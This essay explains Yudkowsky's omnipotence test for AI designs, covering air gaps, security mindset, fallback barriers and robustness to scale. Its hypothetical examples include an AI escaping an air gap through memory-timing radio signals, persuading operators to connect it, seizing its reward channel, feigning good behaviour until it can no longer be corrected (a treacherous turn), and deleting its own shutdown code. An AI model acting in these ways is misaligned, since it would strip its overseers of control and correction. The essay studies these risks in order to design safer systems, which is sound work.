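# The omnipotence test for AI system designs

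## What the test asks and where it came from

To apply the omnipotence test, the designers of an artificial intelligence system consider whether it would still be safe to run if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. A design fails if its safety depends on the system being too ignorant or too weak to do harm. The test comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a short page on the website Arbital last edited on 1 April 2016. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI. He meant the test for advanced systems that act in the world at large, so a chess program need not pass it.

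A modest version of the supposition shows how the test works. Suppose a company has built a capable system that it does not yet trust on the internet, so the engineers keep its computers in a room with no network connection (an air gap). Then the system gets a connection anyway, perhaps because a contractor plugs in the wrong cable. If the system had stayed off the internet only because it had no connection, it can now do whatever the engineers were afraid of. If it is designed not to use any new network until somebody approves it, the engineers find the connection unused and unplug it. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* advises designers to think as if the system will simply get internet access on some random Tuesday. By this standard, a design that relies on the air gap is faulty even before the system gets a connection.

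### The system as a search

Calling a design faulty while the cable is still unplugged and nothing has gone wrong depends on a particular picture of what an AI system does. The system takes a goal, predicts where possible courses of action would lead, and carries out one whose predicted result meets the goal. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives a deliberately trivial example, in which a system with the task of putting one strawberry on a plate searches the strategies it can represent for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for what its search selects, and doesn't imply feelings. The picture fits a planning program exactly, but it fits a network trained on text only to the extent that training has produced planning in it.

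A search for one thing tends to include searches for other things. A system that looks for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is capable enough, also look for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. This happens even if nobody writes a hostile program. If a network connection would help with the task, the system will also search for ways to get one. An air gap doesn't stop that search, so engineers who rely on one are only betting that the system won't find a way to connect.

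A system can also go wrong without malfunctioning. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AI safety mindset*, gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent, which chooses its actions to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives on a reward channel. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the channel and so train the agent to do useful work. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get a higher total by seizing the channel from them, so the formula ranks seizing it above doing the useful work.

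Compare a corroded pipe. It leaks where the corrosion is, it does not move on to the next joint once a fitter has mended this one, and an inspector who has checked all the joints can go home. A search does move on to the next joint. Yudkowsky borrows from logic to state the difference, which comes to this:

- Ordinary engineering: there is a design *d* such that *d* works.
- Computer security: there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* within the opponent's reach, *a* fails against *d*.

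Attackers look for a system's weakest point, whereas the loads on a bridge aren't chosen to find its weakest girder. Requiring security to hold for every attack makes it harder to achieve and also harder to confirm, since a long record of failed attacks gives only probabilistic evidence about the next one.

His illustration is a machine in a fortress that performs a dangerous action only when it receives a twenty-character password. Its builder has proved mathematically that it can only answer yes or no. A cryptographer could still extract the password by timing the refusals. The program compares each attempt with the stored password character by character and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to refuse an attempt that begins correctly. This lets the attacker find the password one character at a time. If each character is one of 95 printable ones, there are about 3.6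 × 10³⁹ possible passwords, but an attacker who can measure the timing needs at most 20 × 95 = 1,900 different attempts, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover timing because the builder hadn't thought of it.

The AI counterpart on Arbital is a computer with no network hardware that still emits mobile-phone signals, because its program times memory accesses to produce them. Another example is a system that persuades its operators to connect it to a network. According to the same page, both examples are slightly misleading because people thought of them, while the strategies to worry about are the ones no one has written down.

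### From *Creating Friendly AI* to Arbital

Yudkowsky had held the core of this view for almost fifteen years when the 2016 page appeared. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information. He thought such solutions might work very well for a while but would fail completely as the system improved. He used the example of a toll bridge, for which a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that AI designers should reason like the engineer and prepare for the more powerful machine. A system that stays friendly with advanced nanotechnology at its disposal will probably stay friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights, but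 the reverse inference is unreliable.

The same treatise has a chapter against what Yudkowsky called the "adversarial attitude". People who adopt it treat an AI like a human they suspect of planning a betrayal, and add safeguard after safeguard against events that could occur only long after the system had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He argued that a sensible programmer and a well-made AI would still agree on the need for safeguards, since a stray radiation hit could flip a bit and damage the system's goals without ill will on anyone's part.

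So the omnipotence test was not a new idea in 2016, but it had changed since 2001. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that an extremely rapid rise to near-absolute power was the most likely course of events, so he was designing for what he expected. In the later version, the test applies even where a sudden gain in power looks improbable. It also allows a wider range of remedies. The treatise called for "unity of will" between the programmers and the machine, whereas a machine that notices something strange and suspends itself can pass the later test. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the treatise that a designer can always make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve, and this applies to both versions.

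The test appeared on Arbital, an attempt at a better Wikipedia in which each page would explain a single concept. In *Arbital postmortem*, Alexei Andreev (2018) recalls that Yudkowsky proposed the project to him around the summer of 2014 and that they started it in January 2015, with Yudkowsky designing the product and Andreev writing all the code. AI safety was the main subject they wanted to explain. They opened a private trial version for MIRI at the end of 2015, but Andreev says many months passed before other people at MIRI slowly began to use it. The page on the test reached its final form a few months into that trial, so it reads like a working note for a small group. It contains a few analogies and a policy proposal but no formal model or experiment.

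Yudkowsky restated the test in *AI safety mindset* and widened it slightly, asking whether an all-powerful version of the system would hurt people or would want to defeat its other safety measures. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the Arbital project ended in 2017, and the staff of LessWrong, a discussion forum, later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages there. In *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), the LessWrong team judged that most of the material had fewer readers than it deserved. Their recommended reading list begins with *AI safety mindset* but doesn't include the page devoted to the test.

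### The companion rules

Arbital places the test under a broader rule, the non-adversarial principle: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities across many fields.) Under this principle, developers should first ask how to build a machine that wants its off switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch against the machine. Similarly, they should ask how to build a system that would not try to do anything on the internet even if it had access, before they consider cutting off that access. Building a machine that works against its own safeguards is like building a toaster with a heating element to brown the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again.

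The principle forbids developers to run a computation that searches for ways to harm them, and the omnipotence test helps them find out whether they are about to run one. They imagine what the system would do without its barriers. If it would do harm, the design already contained a search for ways to do harm, or at least a disposition to start one, and the barriers only hid it.

Yudkowsky gives a related rule in *Niceness is the first line of defense* (last edited January 2017). He says the first line of defence in any sufficiently advanced system is that it does not want to hurt anyone, however much power it has. Designers should begin as though there were no external barriers, because thinking about barriers distracts them from that aim. Arbital's distinction between directing, limiting and opposing shows that a machine need not be benevolent to be acceptable, although the title taken alone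 suggests otherwise.

Directing a system means getting it to want the right thing. A well-directed system with full internet access uses it well, because it understands which actions have good results and prefers them. Limiting a system means that it does not think or act in areas where its developers have not finished their work. A limited system given an internet feed does nothing with it, even if it has not judged the internet to be dangerous, because its programmers have not yet approved the internet as a subject for it to plan about. Opposing a system means trying to stop it from succeeding at the wrong thing, on the assumption that it would do the wrong thing if it could. Developers who oppose a system might install an air gap and then put the processors inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the system can use its memory accesses to transmit by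 radio.

When the cable is connected on Tuesday, the air gap is gone, and a plan that consisted only of opposing the system offers no more protection. Directing or limiting the system works with or without the cable. Either way, the developers have no harmful search to defeat, because a directed system searches for things they would be glad for it to find, and a limited one does not search in that area at all. "Niceness" in the slogan therefore has to cover both, since a machine with no particular benevolence about the internet can satisfy the rule by leaving the internet alone.

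Ordinary reliability work, such as preventing memory leaks and the build-up of rounding errors, fits none of these headings, so Arbital tentatively puts it in a separate category, "stabilizing". Leaks and rounding errors are passive faults, like the corroded pipe, and a sufficiently advanced system would repair them in itself without prompting.

### Barriers as fallbacks

Yudkowsky still recommends barriers, but asks developers to add them only after the main design is done. Developers first assume that every barrier will fail, and design a system that remains harmless, or stops safely, whatever it comes to know or becomes able to do. They then assume that this design has failed too, and add barriers, such as the Faraday cage, that would prevent a total catastrophe as long as the system has only realistic powers and cannot break the laws of physics. At this stage they also estimate what the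 system can actually do. These estimates had no place in the main design, but developers need them to choose barriers sensibly.

Arbital explains the order by comparison with a nuclear power station. The reactor has a concrete containment shell in case the core melts. Its operators intend never to need the shell, but they build it because plans go wrong. They would not accept a plan that melts the core just because the shell will hold. An air gap should be the same kind of backup. Developers would be unwise to connect an unfinished system to the internet just because its main design is supposed to be safe.

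The hardware doesn't show whether developers are following this advice, because the air gap and the cage look the same either way. If the system tried to escape, developers who had relied on the air gap would regard the attempt as what the air gap was for, while those who had followed the prescribed order would be astonished and would look for the false assumption, even if the barrier had held.

The comparison with the reactor fails in one respect. Engineers can calculate the heat and pressure that a melting core would put on the concrete, and the core does not search for a way out. If an air gap is ever needed, the AI will be searching for a way past it, so no one can rate the gap in advance as they would rate concrete. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky calls security against a superintelligence unobtainable, and adds that people who did obtain it would have great difficulty knowing that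 they had. Arbital accordingly claims little for fallback measures. It says only that a big red lever that cuts the electricity to the whole computing centre might work, and that it might add a little more probable safety if everything before it had failed.

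## What is being supposed, and what counts as passing

Developers who want a system to stay harmless at any level of knowledge and power are promising far more than engineers usually promise about a machine. To state the difference precisely, let *D* be a design, *K* what the system knows, and *A* its option set, meaning all the actions its abilities and surroundings allow. Then *D*(*K*, *A*) is what the system does when it knows *K* and can choose from *A*. The system starts with knowledge *K₀* and options *A₀*, and its designers estimate upper bounds, *K*⁺ and *A*⁺, that they don't expect it to pass.

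- Ordinary safety claim: for every *K* between *K₀* and *K*⁺, and every *A* between *A₀* and *A*⁺, *D*(*K*, *A*) is not catastrophic.
- Omnipotence test: for every *K* from *K₀* upwards, and every *A* from *A₀* upwards, however large, *D*(*K*, *A*) is not catastrophic.

The ordinary claim supports the argument for safety only if the system stays below the bounds. The engineers with the air gap had left the internet out of *A*⁺. Once the contractor plugged in the cable, their claim no longer covered what the system did, although nothing inside the system had changed. An option set can grow like this because it depends on circumstances as well as skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* draws a matching distinction, defining power as ability plus opportunity.

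Yudkowsky objects to such assumptions only when designers make them "in a non-failsafe way". They may assume that the system cannot learn some fact, as long as it stops safely if they are wrong. He also puts the burden of proof on designers. A lack of assured reliability counts against a design just as a predictable failure does, so designers who can't tell what their system would do with unlimited power have to treat that uncertainty as a fault.

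### Three ways to pass

A system can pass in three ways. The most demanding is to stay aligned, which means that it keeps pursuing what its designers intended and uses its new power well. It can also pass by causing no catastrophe, even if it does nothing useful with the power. For example, a system that chooses only among plans its users have approved will ignore new options, however many there are. Finally, it can fail safely by detecting that something strange has happened and suspending itself to disk, which saves its state and stops it running. Yudkowsky concedes that there may be no design that could use unlimited power safely, but he thinks a system ought to be able to recognise that situation and stop.

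Since any of the three counts as passing, a program that halts as soon as it runs passes the test. Designers can therefore use the test to reject designs, but not to find out which of the remaining ones are worth building.

For a system to fail safely, stopping must be harmless, which it isn't for a system that controls hospital ventilators. The routine that stops the system must also survive the growth it is meant to detect. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes a block of code that recognises a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets the programmers edit its goals. It works in every trial. Later, a more advanced version of the AI works out that this code can only reduce how well it achieves its current goals, and deletes it. The design fails the omnipotence test, even though it worked in every trial, because at high *K* the system has a reason to remove its own safeguard.

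### Four meanings of "omnipotent"

Philosophers of religion have studied the literal meaning of omnipotence for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the power to bring about anything whatever, including contradictions such as a shapeless cube, from maximal power, which no being could exceed. Aquinas and Maimonides rejected the first as incoherent, and it isn't useful to AI designers either. James Ross's definition, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, is the closest match to Yudkowsky's phrase "directly ordain any possible outcome". For Ross, a being is omnipotent if every state of affairs that could have been otherwise obtains exactly when that being effectively chooses it.

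Taken strictly, Ross's definition is too strong for the test because, as William Mann showed, a being that meets it cannot leave anything for others to decide. A system like that could not pause and ask its operators for a decision. Designers should instead suppose that the system can bring about any outcome it selects and can also decline to select one. The system becomes omnipotent suddenly and need not stay so, which avoids the old puzzle about making a stone too heavy for its maker to lift. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that puzzle troubles only a being that is necessarily omnipotent at all times. A temporarily omnipotent being can make the stone and lose its omnipotence by doing so, much as a system gives up its power when it suspends itself to disk.

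The same encyclopedia reports an example from Erik Wielenberg that is close to what the designers want. Hercules is strong enough to lift any weight, but he can't lift one stone because it is too slippery to grip. The designers likewise suppose that their system has unlimited power and check whether anything would still keep it from doing harm.

On a weaker reading, the system has as much ability as physics allows. It still cannot know every fact about the future, however intelligent it is. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small measurement errors grow exponentially, and after about ten days a detailed weather forecast is less accurate than the historical average for the date. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Quantum uncertainty limits how small the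 errors can be, so no system can extend the forecast indefinitely.

These limits are less reassuring than one might hope, because a capable system could pursue a goal by correcting course along the way, as a ship's crew can reach port through weather that nobody forecast. Yudkowsky lets designers count on physical limits only for fallback measures, so the main design has to pass the test read literally.

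Designers can also keep most of the scenario realistic and set one background variable to an absurd value. In Yudkowsky's example, the variable is speed. Programmers plan to watch their system for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one, which assumes that no gain will come faster than they can react. When they suppose that a gain takes a millisecond, they see that nobody could press the button in time, so they redesign the system to detect such gains and wait for their approval. This version is the easiest to use because designers can go down their list of assumptions and suppose each one false, but they may miss failures that occur only when several assumptions are false together. For example, a design might survive sudden gains if people can read its logs, and survive unreadable logs if gains are slow, yet fail when gains are sudden and the logs are unreadable.

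Finally, one part of a system may become far stronger than the rest. If one component proposes plans and another checks them for faults, a proposer that improves much faster may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Designers won't discover this by imagining that both are omnipotent, because that supposition is contradictory when the two are at odds. In an argument given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, one omnipotent agent tries to move a feather while another tries to keep it still. Neither succeeds, so neither is omnipotent. Designers of such a system therefore have to suppose that its parts are unequal, and in a published exchange about his page, Yudkowsky said he wanted safety in that case too.

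### Knowledge and power

Yudkowsky supposes a system that is both omniscient and omnipotent, but the two properties expose different faults. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he imagined a device with power but no knowledge. The device, called the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to try to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. The device has no mind and can't take instructions in English, so he sets it to favour futures in which her body is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

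Knowledge would not have helped, because a device that understood anatomy, grief and everything the man hoped for would still have ranked futures by distance and put the explosion first. A rescue robot that does aim to get her out alive might take a staircase that it wrongly believes is sound, but it would take another route if it knew all the facts. Omniscience prevents mistakes that come from ignorance, but not those that come from aiming at something other than what people care about.

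Arbital's semi-formal treatment puts the difference in terms of two scales. *V* measures what people really value, with zero for the result of never running the AI, and *U* measures what the AI pursues. From a narrow set of policies, Π₁, the AI chooses the one for which it expects the highest *U*. Later it does the same with a wider set, Π₂:

- *V*(best policy in Π₁ by *U*) > 0
- *V*(best policy in Π₂ by *U*) < 0

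The goal *U* is the same in both lines. An AI that pursues smiles will please its users as long as doing its job well is the only way to make them smile. With more options, it may give them heroin or cover everything in reach with molecular smiley faces. Supposing omnipotence means enlarging Π until it contains every policy. Supposing omniscience means replacing the AI's expectations with the truth, which changes how accurately it pursues *U* but not *U* itself. In practice the two overlap, because an AI that learns chemistry can think of policies it couldn't think of before.

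Extra knowledge can make matters worse even if it gives the AI no new options. An AI that pursues smiles and knows little psychology might start tickling people, and its programmers would see that something was wrong. One that understands its programmers can foresee that they would edit its goals if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Arbital uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this, a treacherous turn. The programmers expect a good outcome as measured by *V*, while the better-informed AI already expects a bad one.

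All this assumes that a system can know what people value without valuing it too. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) states the general claim, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. The main philosophical rival is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motive to do it. If that were true of machines, and if there were moral facts to know, an omniscient machine might have some good will. Yudkowsky denies this in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered point by point. Yudkowsky also observes there that an AI devoted to making paperclips would not hate anyone, but could use the atoms in people's bodies. Caplan wasn't sure what some of the jargon meant, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

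*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has sometimes been cited as evidence that Yudkowsky expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He rejected that reading in a note added in 2024. His point was about how much people would have to get into a machine's goals, and he did not doubt that the machine could predict what they wanted.

### Safe at the top, dangerous in the middle

The requirement covers every *K* and *A* from the starting point upwards, so designers who ask only what an omnipotent system would do are checking only the top of the range. A system that is harmless there could still be harmful lower down, because harm sometimes disappears as ability grows.

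One of Arbital's own examples is a fault that appears as an AI grows more capable but would disappear if it were omniscient. The AI gives simpler explanations of the universe higher probability, and it places no limit on how much a large outcome can matter. Early on it considers ordinary hypotheses and acts sensibly. As it becomes more capable, it considers universes so vast that the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks. One chance in 10²⁰ of helping 10³⁰ people then counts as much as helping 10¹⁰ people for certain, and remote possibilities dominate its decisions. Full omniscience would remove the problem because the AI would know which hypothesis was true, so designers who imagined only the omniscient version would miss the fault. A system whose only goal is to be switched off raises a similar worry, since an omnipotent one could switch itself off at once, while a moderately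 capable one might have to frighten people into doing it.

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, introduced the term "robustness to scale" for designs that keep working, or at least fail gracefully, as capabilities change. He distinguished three kinds. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the system being weak. He suggested checking this by imagining that the system had fully maximised whatever it optimises for. A design is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on its parts, such as the proposer and the checker, being similarly strong. It is robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on the system being strong enough.

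The omnipotence test does not cover scaling down. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It does nothing they would object to if its predictions are perfect, but errors can multiply if they are not, particularly if the system stacks predicted people, each relying on the last. If a chain contains a hundred independent predictions, each right 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right only about 37 per cent of the time, and the system may end up pursuing a more or less random goal. Garrabrant didn't think designers could keep such a system working at low ability, but they might at least make it fail gracefully.

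The memory leaks and rounding errors that Arbital puts under "stabilizing" also belong here, since a weaker system might not repair them. They matter if developers intend to keep the system's abilities modest, or if an early error alters the system's goals in a way that later, more capable versions choose to preserve.

Adam Shimi, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote in 2022 that he had long seen little point in robustness to scaling down, because it seemed to be a criticism of solutions that work in the limit, and nobody had one. He found it more useful once he applied it to the safety method instead of the AI. Some researchers had argued that all of alignment reduces to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because people who could read everything an AI was thinking would catch every problem in time. Shimi replied that the argument fails if their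 methods are very good but can't read everything, or nearly everything. He made the same objection to the idea that coordinating many AIs for many people becomes easy once one AI serves one person well. That would require an AI that learned and pursued what its owner would want after full reflection, and researchers will probably first have one that just follows instructions without killing anybody.

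Designers who apply the omnipotence test drop the optimistic assumption that the system will stay weak, while Shimi's check removes the optimistic assumption that their own methods will work perfectly. A plan can easily depend on both.

### "The same system" when the system is a neural network

So far, only the system's knowledge and options have changed. This makes sense for a planning program, which keeps its goal, its model of the world and its available actions in separate parts of the code. With unlimited knowledge, the program would have the same goal and a perfect model. Arbital relies on this separation when it attributes the smile-seeking AI's harmful behavior to an unchanged decision system in a new context. Arbital lists separately the case of an AI whose internal properties change as it becomes smarter.

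A neural network's knowledge and behavior are harder to separate, because both depend on the same large collection of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts. Yudkowsky asks about "the executing AI code", but the code that runs a network is mostly routine arithmetic and could be identical in a harmless network and a dangerous one. Developers can add knowledge by training the network further, which changes the weights and perhaps also its goals, or by giving it more text as input. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) discusses the risk that text accumulated during ordinary activities such as research could unintentionally shift a model's beliefs.

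*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows how closely belief and conduct can be tied. In one experiment, researchers told models that they were ordinary people talking with a counsellor, and trained them to hold beliefs drawn from pairs, one negative and one positive. After the researchers removed the role or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the models still chose the trained belief on a questionnaire more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting, though the shift fell to 44 to 88 per cent of its original size. The beliefs also changed behaviour on tasks unrelated to the questionnaire, though not always in the predicted direction. Factual accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs in two of the models, and was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with negative beliefs in a third.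 Developers can therefore change a network's conduct by changing its beliefs while its factual knowledge stays nearly the same. However, these beliefs are more like attitudes than facts about chemistry, and teaching a network the melting point of tin might not change its conduct.

These networks also may not have beliefs and goals to hold fixed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that even on theories that identify beliefs with internal representations, a belief has to play the right role in a larger system and generally can't be wholly separated from desires. If a network's representations don't guide its behaviour consistently from one prompt to the next, it is unclear whether they count as beliefs.

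One answer is to define knowledge by behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the view that language agents, systems built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. One such account requires only the right dispositions to think and act, wherever the system stores them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) proposes a practical counterpart, which is to fine-tune a model to act on any fact in a marked part of its prompt as though it had learned the fact in its original training. An answer fails if the model mentions where the fact came from, even in its private reasoning. If the method works, researchers can keep the weights fixed and vary *K* from one prompt to the next. They could supply only a finite number of facts this way, and the fine-tuned model is not quite the model they started with.

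A better reply is to apply the test to the argument for safety instead of to an imaginary omnipotent network. Developers write down why they believe their system is safe, cross out every premise about what it cannot know or do, and check whether the remaining premises still support the conclusion. They can do this without deciding where a network's goals are stored. If their only premise was that the model couldn't plan an attack, no argument remains. A record of the model stopping at unapproved tools in every trial would remain, but the trials all took place below *A*⁺, so the developers still need grounds for thinking that the habit would persist above it. Until they have those grounds, the design fails under Yudkowsky's burden of proof. The drawback of this reply is that a network might be harmless at any level of power and still fail because nobody understands it well enough to explain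 why it is harmless.

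## The argument for the test, premise by premise

Yudkowsky argues for the omnipotence test largely by asking questions. Why would anyone write a program that would hurt them if it knew enough and could do enough? Why not write different code instead? The questions take several things for granted, and a developer could dispute any of them. Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

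1. Nobody can put a confident upper bound on the power or speed of an advanced AI system.
2. A safety claim that needs such a bound is no surer than the bound.
3. If a design predictably fails in an extreme case, it has a more general flaw.
4. A system that searches for a way to do harm already has a bug, even if the search finds nothing.
5. The developers could write different code, which would not run that search.

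If all five premises are true, developers should treat any predicted misuse of unlimited power as a bug and fix it, however unlikely the system is ever to have such power.

### How sure anyone can be of a limit

In the premise about bounds, Yudkowsky claims only that there are obstacles to becoming extremely confident of a guess about an advanced system's limits. Such a system does have limits, since physics imposes some, and developers may guess them correctly.

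Cryptographers have often misjudged what an opponent could do, even against very small systems. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham study protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another over a network. In one that Denning and Sacco published in 1982, Alice sends Bob a key for a private conversation. She adds the time and signs the package so that Bob knows it came from her, then encrypts it so that only Bob can open it. But the signed package doesn't name its intended recipient, so Bob can take it out, encrypt it again for Charlie, and pass himself off as Alice until the timestamp expires. Nobody noticed this flaw for twelve years. A protocol that Needham himself published with Schroeder in 1978 had a flaw that went undiscovered for seventeen years.

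These protocols were a few lines long, and experts knew the opponent's basic moves, which were to intercept, alter and resend messages. Developers who want to bound what an advanced AI system can do must consider everything it could say to people, every program it could write and whatever its hardware does physically. Their bound is unlikely to be more reliable than the cryptographers' was.

Some bounds are better than others. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this in the comments on Yudkowsky's page when they discussed a system with one part far stronger than another. He didn't expect large gaps to open up unnoticed. The question of why anyone should think the real gap small enough didn't trouble him either, at least where developers can state fairly precisely how large a gap their design tolerates. Yudkowsky replied that the system should then detect a gap that is too large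 and limit the stronger part or suspend itself. The two positions overlap, because a detector needs the kind of precise threshold that Christiano had in mind. They differ over whether developers may leave the detector out because they think a large gap improbable.

Developers can also test an existing model, which gives them some evidence about its limits and weaker evidence about its successor's. So the premise is most plausible for systems nobody has built yet, and Yudkowsky meant the test for those.

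### What a bound is worth

Let *B* stand for the statement that the bound holds. The probability that the system is safe is then

P(safe) = P(*B*) × P(safe if *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(safe if not *B*).

Suppose the developers are 95 per cent sure that the bound holds and can prove that the system is safe if it does. They have no argument about the remaining 5 per cent of cases, where the bound fails. If the system would certainly do harm in those cases, the probability that it is safe is 95 per cent. If it would be harmless in half of them, the probability is 97.5 per cent. A system can therefore be more likely to be safe than its bound is to be true. But developers whose only argument is the bound can't justify claiming the extra 2.5 points, and in that sense the premise is correct.

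A bound also tends to look surer than it is, because one short sentence can stand for a great many claims. "The system cannot reach the internet" means that the cable is out, that the processors emit no usable radio signal, that no engineer will carry a file out on a memory stick, and so on. Suppose there are 1,000 such routes, that they are independent, and that the engineers are right to be 99.9 per cent sure of each one. The chance that all of them are closed is

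0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

On average one route is open. To be 99 per cent sure that every route is closed, the engineers would have to be about 99.999 per cent sure of each.

Real errors are seldom independent, and correlation between them raises the chance that all the routes are closed. If the routes fall into a hundred groups of ten, and a single fault opens all ten routes in a group, there are only a hundred separate chances of failure, and the chance that every route is closed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If one fault would open all 1,000 routes and nothing else would open any, that chance is 99.9 per cent. But the engineers' estimates may also be wrong together, because one faulty method of checking would make them overconfident about every route. If the true chance that each route is closed is 99 per cent, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are closed falls to about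 1 in 23,000.

When engineers stack several barriers across one route, correlation between the barriers' failures makes the stack weaker than it would be if they failed independently. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character named Amber thinks of encrypting a password file and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. A security professional asks why she doesn't encrypt that key too, and continue until there are seven. If a thief had a 1 in 10 chance of getting each key, independently, the chance of getting all seven would be 1 in 10 million. But a thief who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can read the other six keys the same way, so the chance of getting all seven is not far below 1 in 10. Similarly, seven barriers around an AI system give little more protection than one if they all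 rest on the same belief about its hardware.

These figures cover only the routes that somebody has listed. Anderson and Needham describe prepayment electricity meters that accept tokens bought from a shop. The designers of one system protected the amount of money encoded on the token but forgot the tariff code. People could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever. The designers could have been 99.9 per cent sure of everything on their list and still have missed this attack, because the tariff code wasn't on the list.

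### Security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) names the habit of looking for the missing item on the list. He remembers opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to send to the manufacturer with a delivery address. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address written on the card. He says engineers mostly think about how to make things work, whereas security professionals think about how to make them fail. He praises a university course that trains students to think this way about everyday things. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name.

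Yudkowsky thinks that imagining attacks and blocking them one by one is the easier half of the skill. Coral, the security professional in MIRI's dialogue, calls it "ordinary paranoia". The harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own reasoning. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the password file, and hides it. Coral doesn't like having to assume that no one can read the file, so she would have the computer store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the results. A thief who reads the file finds nothing he can type in to get access. The argument for the system's security no longer relies on the file being secret, but it now relies on nobody being able to reverse the function, and an omniscient thief could.

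To practise the skill, Coral suggests writing down the factual beliefs on which a system's security depends, without words such as "enough" or "too hard", and then asking whether one really believes them. For a login page, the list might begin with the beliefs that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities) and that no attacker can make more than a trillion attempts. The second belief depends on three others, namely that the server rejects attempts less than a second apart, that the attacker gives up within a month, and that he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections allow about 780 billion attempts, which is below the trillion assumed and gives a chance of roughly 1 in 1,400 of guessing a particular 50-bit password.

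Two of these beliefs, the month and the 300,000 connections, limit the opponent's power. So the security mindset, as Yudkowsky presents it, permits such limits as long as people state them openly and believe them. The omnipotence test is stricter because, in the main design of an advanced system, developers have to remove both limits and see what is left.

### Whether an extreme failure shows a general flaw

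Yudkowsky defends this strictness with an example about NASA. Suppose its engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash the flight code and make a rocket's engines explode. They would call this a major bug even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because correct code wouldn't blow up the engines under any alignment. The alignment is only the case they happened to find, and it shows that the code mishandles some wider class of cases.

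NASA has faced a milder version of this problem. For years it chose Space Shuttle launch dates that avoided the turn of the year, which is roughly what Yudkowsky says it wouldn't do. The Shuttle's designers had not meant it to be in flight at New Year. *STS-116/12A.1 Year End Roll-over (YERO) Options* (Ceccacci, Knight and Stich, 2006) explains that when the year ended, the master clock on board would go back to day 1 while the flight software counted on to day 366. The flight computers would then fall back on their own clocks, which could drift by seven and a half seconds a day. In Nextgov's *Shuttle's clock could mean bad time for space program* (2006), a NASA spokesman says the flaw didn't affect the safety of the flight, and a Boeing spokesman says NASA decided against a redesign in 2004 because each software change required a costly recertification.

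That was a defensible decision, because the date of New Year is known in advance and doesn't change in response to the shuttle's weak clock. But the workaround depended on slack in the schedule. By late 2006 NASA had limited time to finish the International Space Station before the shuttle's retirement, and it wanted the option of launching in late December, so the engineers had to examine the problem they had been avoiding. Ceccacci and colleagues reported that nobody understood well how the clock error would interact with navigation and guidance. The engineers could reload the computers' operating system in orbit as a remedy, but no shuttle crew had ever done that. According to *NASA defer New Year's Eve YERO test* (Bergin, 2007), the ability to fly through New Year became a requirement of the shuttle programme soon afterwards. The rollover did point to a wider gap in the engineers' knowledge,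 as the premise predicts, but that doesn't mean they had been wrong to work around it for so long.

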